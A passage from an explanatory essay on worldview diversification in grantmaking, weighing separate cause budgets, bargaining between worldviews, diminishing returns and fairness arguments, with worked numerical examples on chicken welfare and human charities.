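Open Philanthropy gives an example of a funding opportunity that separate budgets can protect. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, the best ordinary human charities improve one year of human life for $500, and a year of chicken life counts for 0.5% of a human one. The campaigns are then worth 5 human years per dollar, 2,500 times as much as the charities. Suppose also that a new treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. At 2 human years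 per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as good as the charities, but a funder that averages would still choose the campaigns over it, while a funder with a separate human budget would fund the treatment.

### Reasons to hedge anyway

Bargaining could prevent much of the waste. Open Philanthropy considered modelling worldviews as agents that trade with each other, so that a worldview gets more money in years when it has unusually good opportunities. The loan between the human and animal budgets is a simple trade of this kind. Sempere objects that the resulting exchange rates would depend on arbitrary features such as each side's stubbornness or negotiating skill. He suspects that a funder would usually do better to ask itself directly how much it values each outcome, but admits that estimates for speculative causes are still very rudimentary. Bargaining can begin before those estimates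 are any good, though a staff member who negotiates for a worldview may exaggerate how good its opportunities are.

Hedging can also make sense without any disagreement about values, because the best opportunities in a field run out. Karnofsky guessed that ten times as much money for a typical cause would do only about twice as much good. Suppose nine of ten causes would each do 1 unit of good with an equal share of the money, and the best would do 5. Spreading the money evenly would then do 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best cause would do 10. But with these figures, concentrating the money is better if the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others, and the hen campaigns might be 100 or 10,000 times as good as the malaria charity.

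However, differences that large may be mistakes. Berger says he still finds worldview diversification attractive partly because expected-value estimates are unreliable. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the cause that looks best has probably been greatly overestimated. Working in several fields also keeps staff and knowledge available in case the organisation changes its mind. These are good reasons to spread resources, but they support adjusting the shares as evidence comes in rather than fixing them permanently.

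Karnofsky's third argument concerns fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will end up with most of the money might all agree that whoever gets it should fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. Karnofsky estimates that the rich person's own cause would then do half as much good as it would with all the money, while everyone else's causes would do far more.

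This argument works best when the theories belong to actual people. MacAskill and colleagues observe that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A government whose citizens hold conflicting values can owe each group some influence over a decision about AI, even if officials find one group's ethics unconvincing. Fairness gives a company no such reason to divide its safety budget equally between a team that fears terrorism and a team that fears sabotage by AI. Both teams want to prevent the same deaths, and the company should fund whichever work is likely to prevent more of them.
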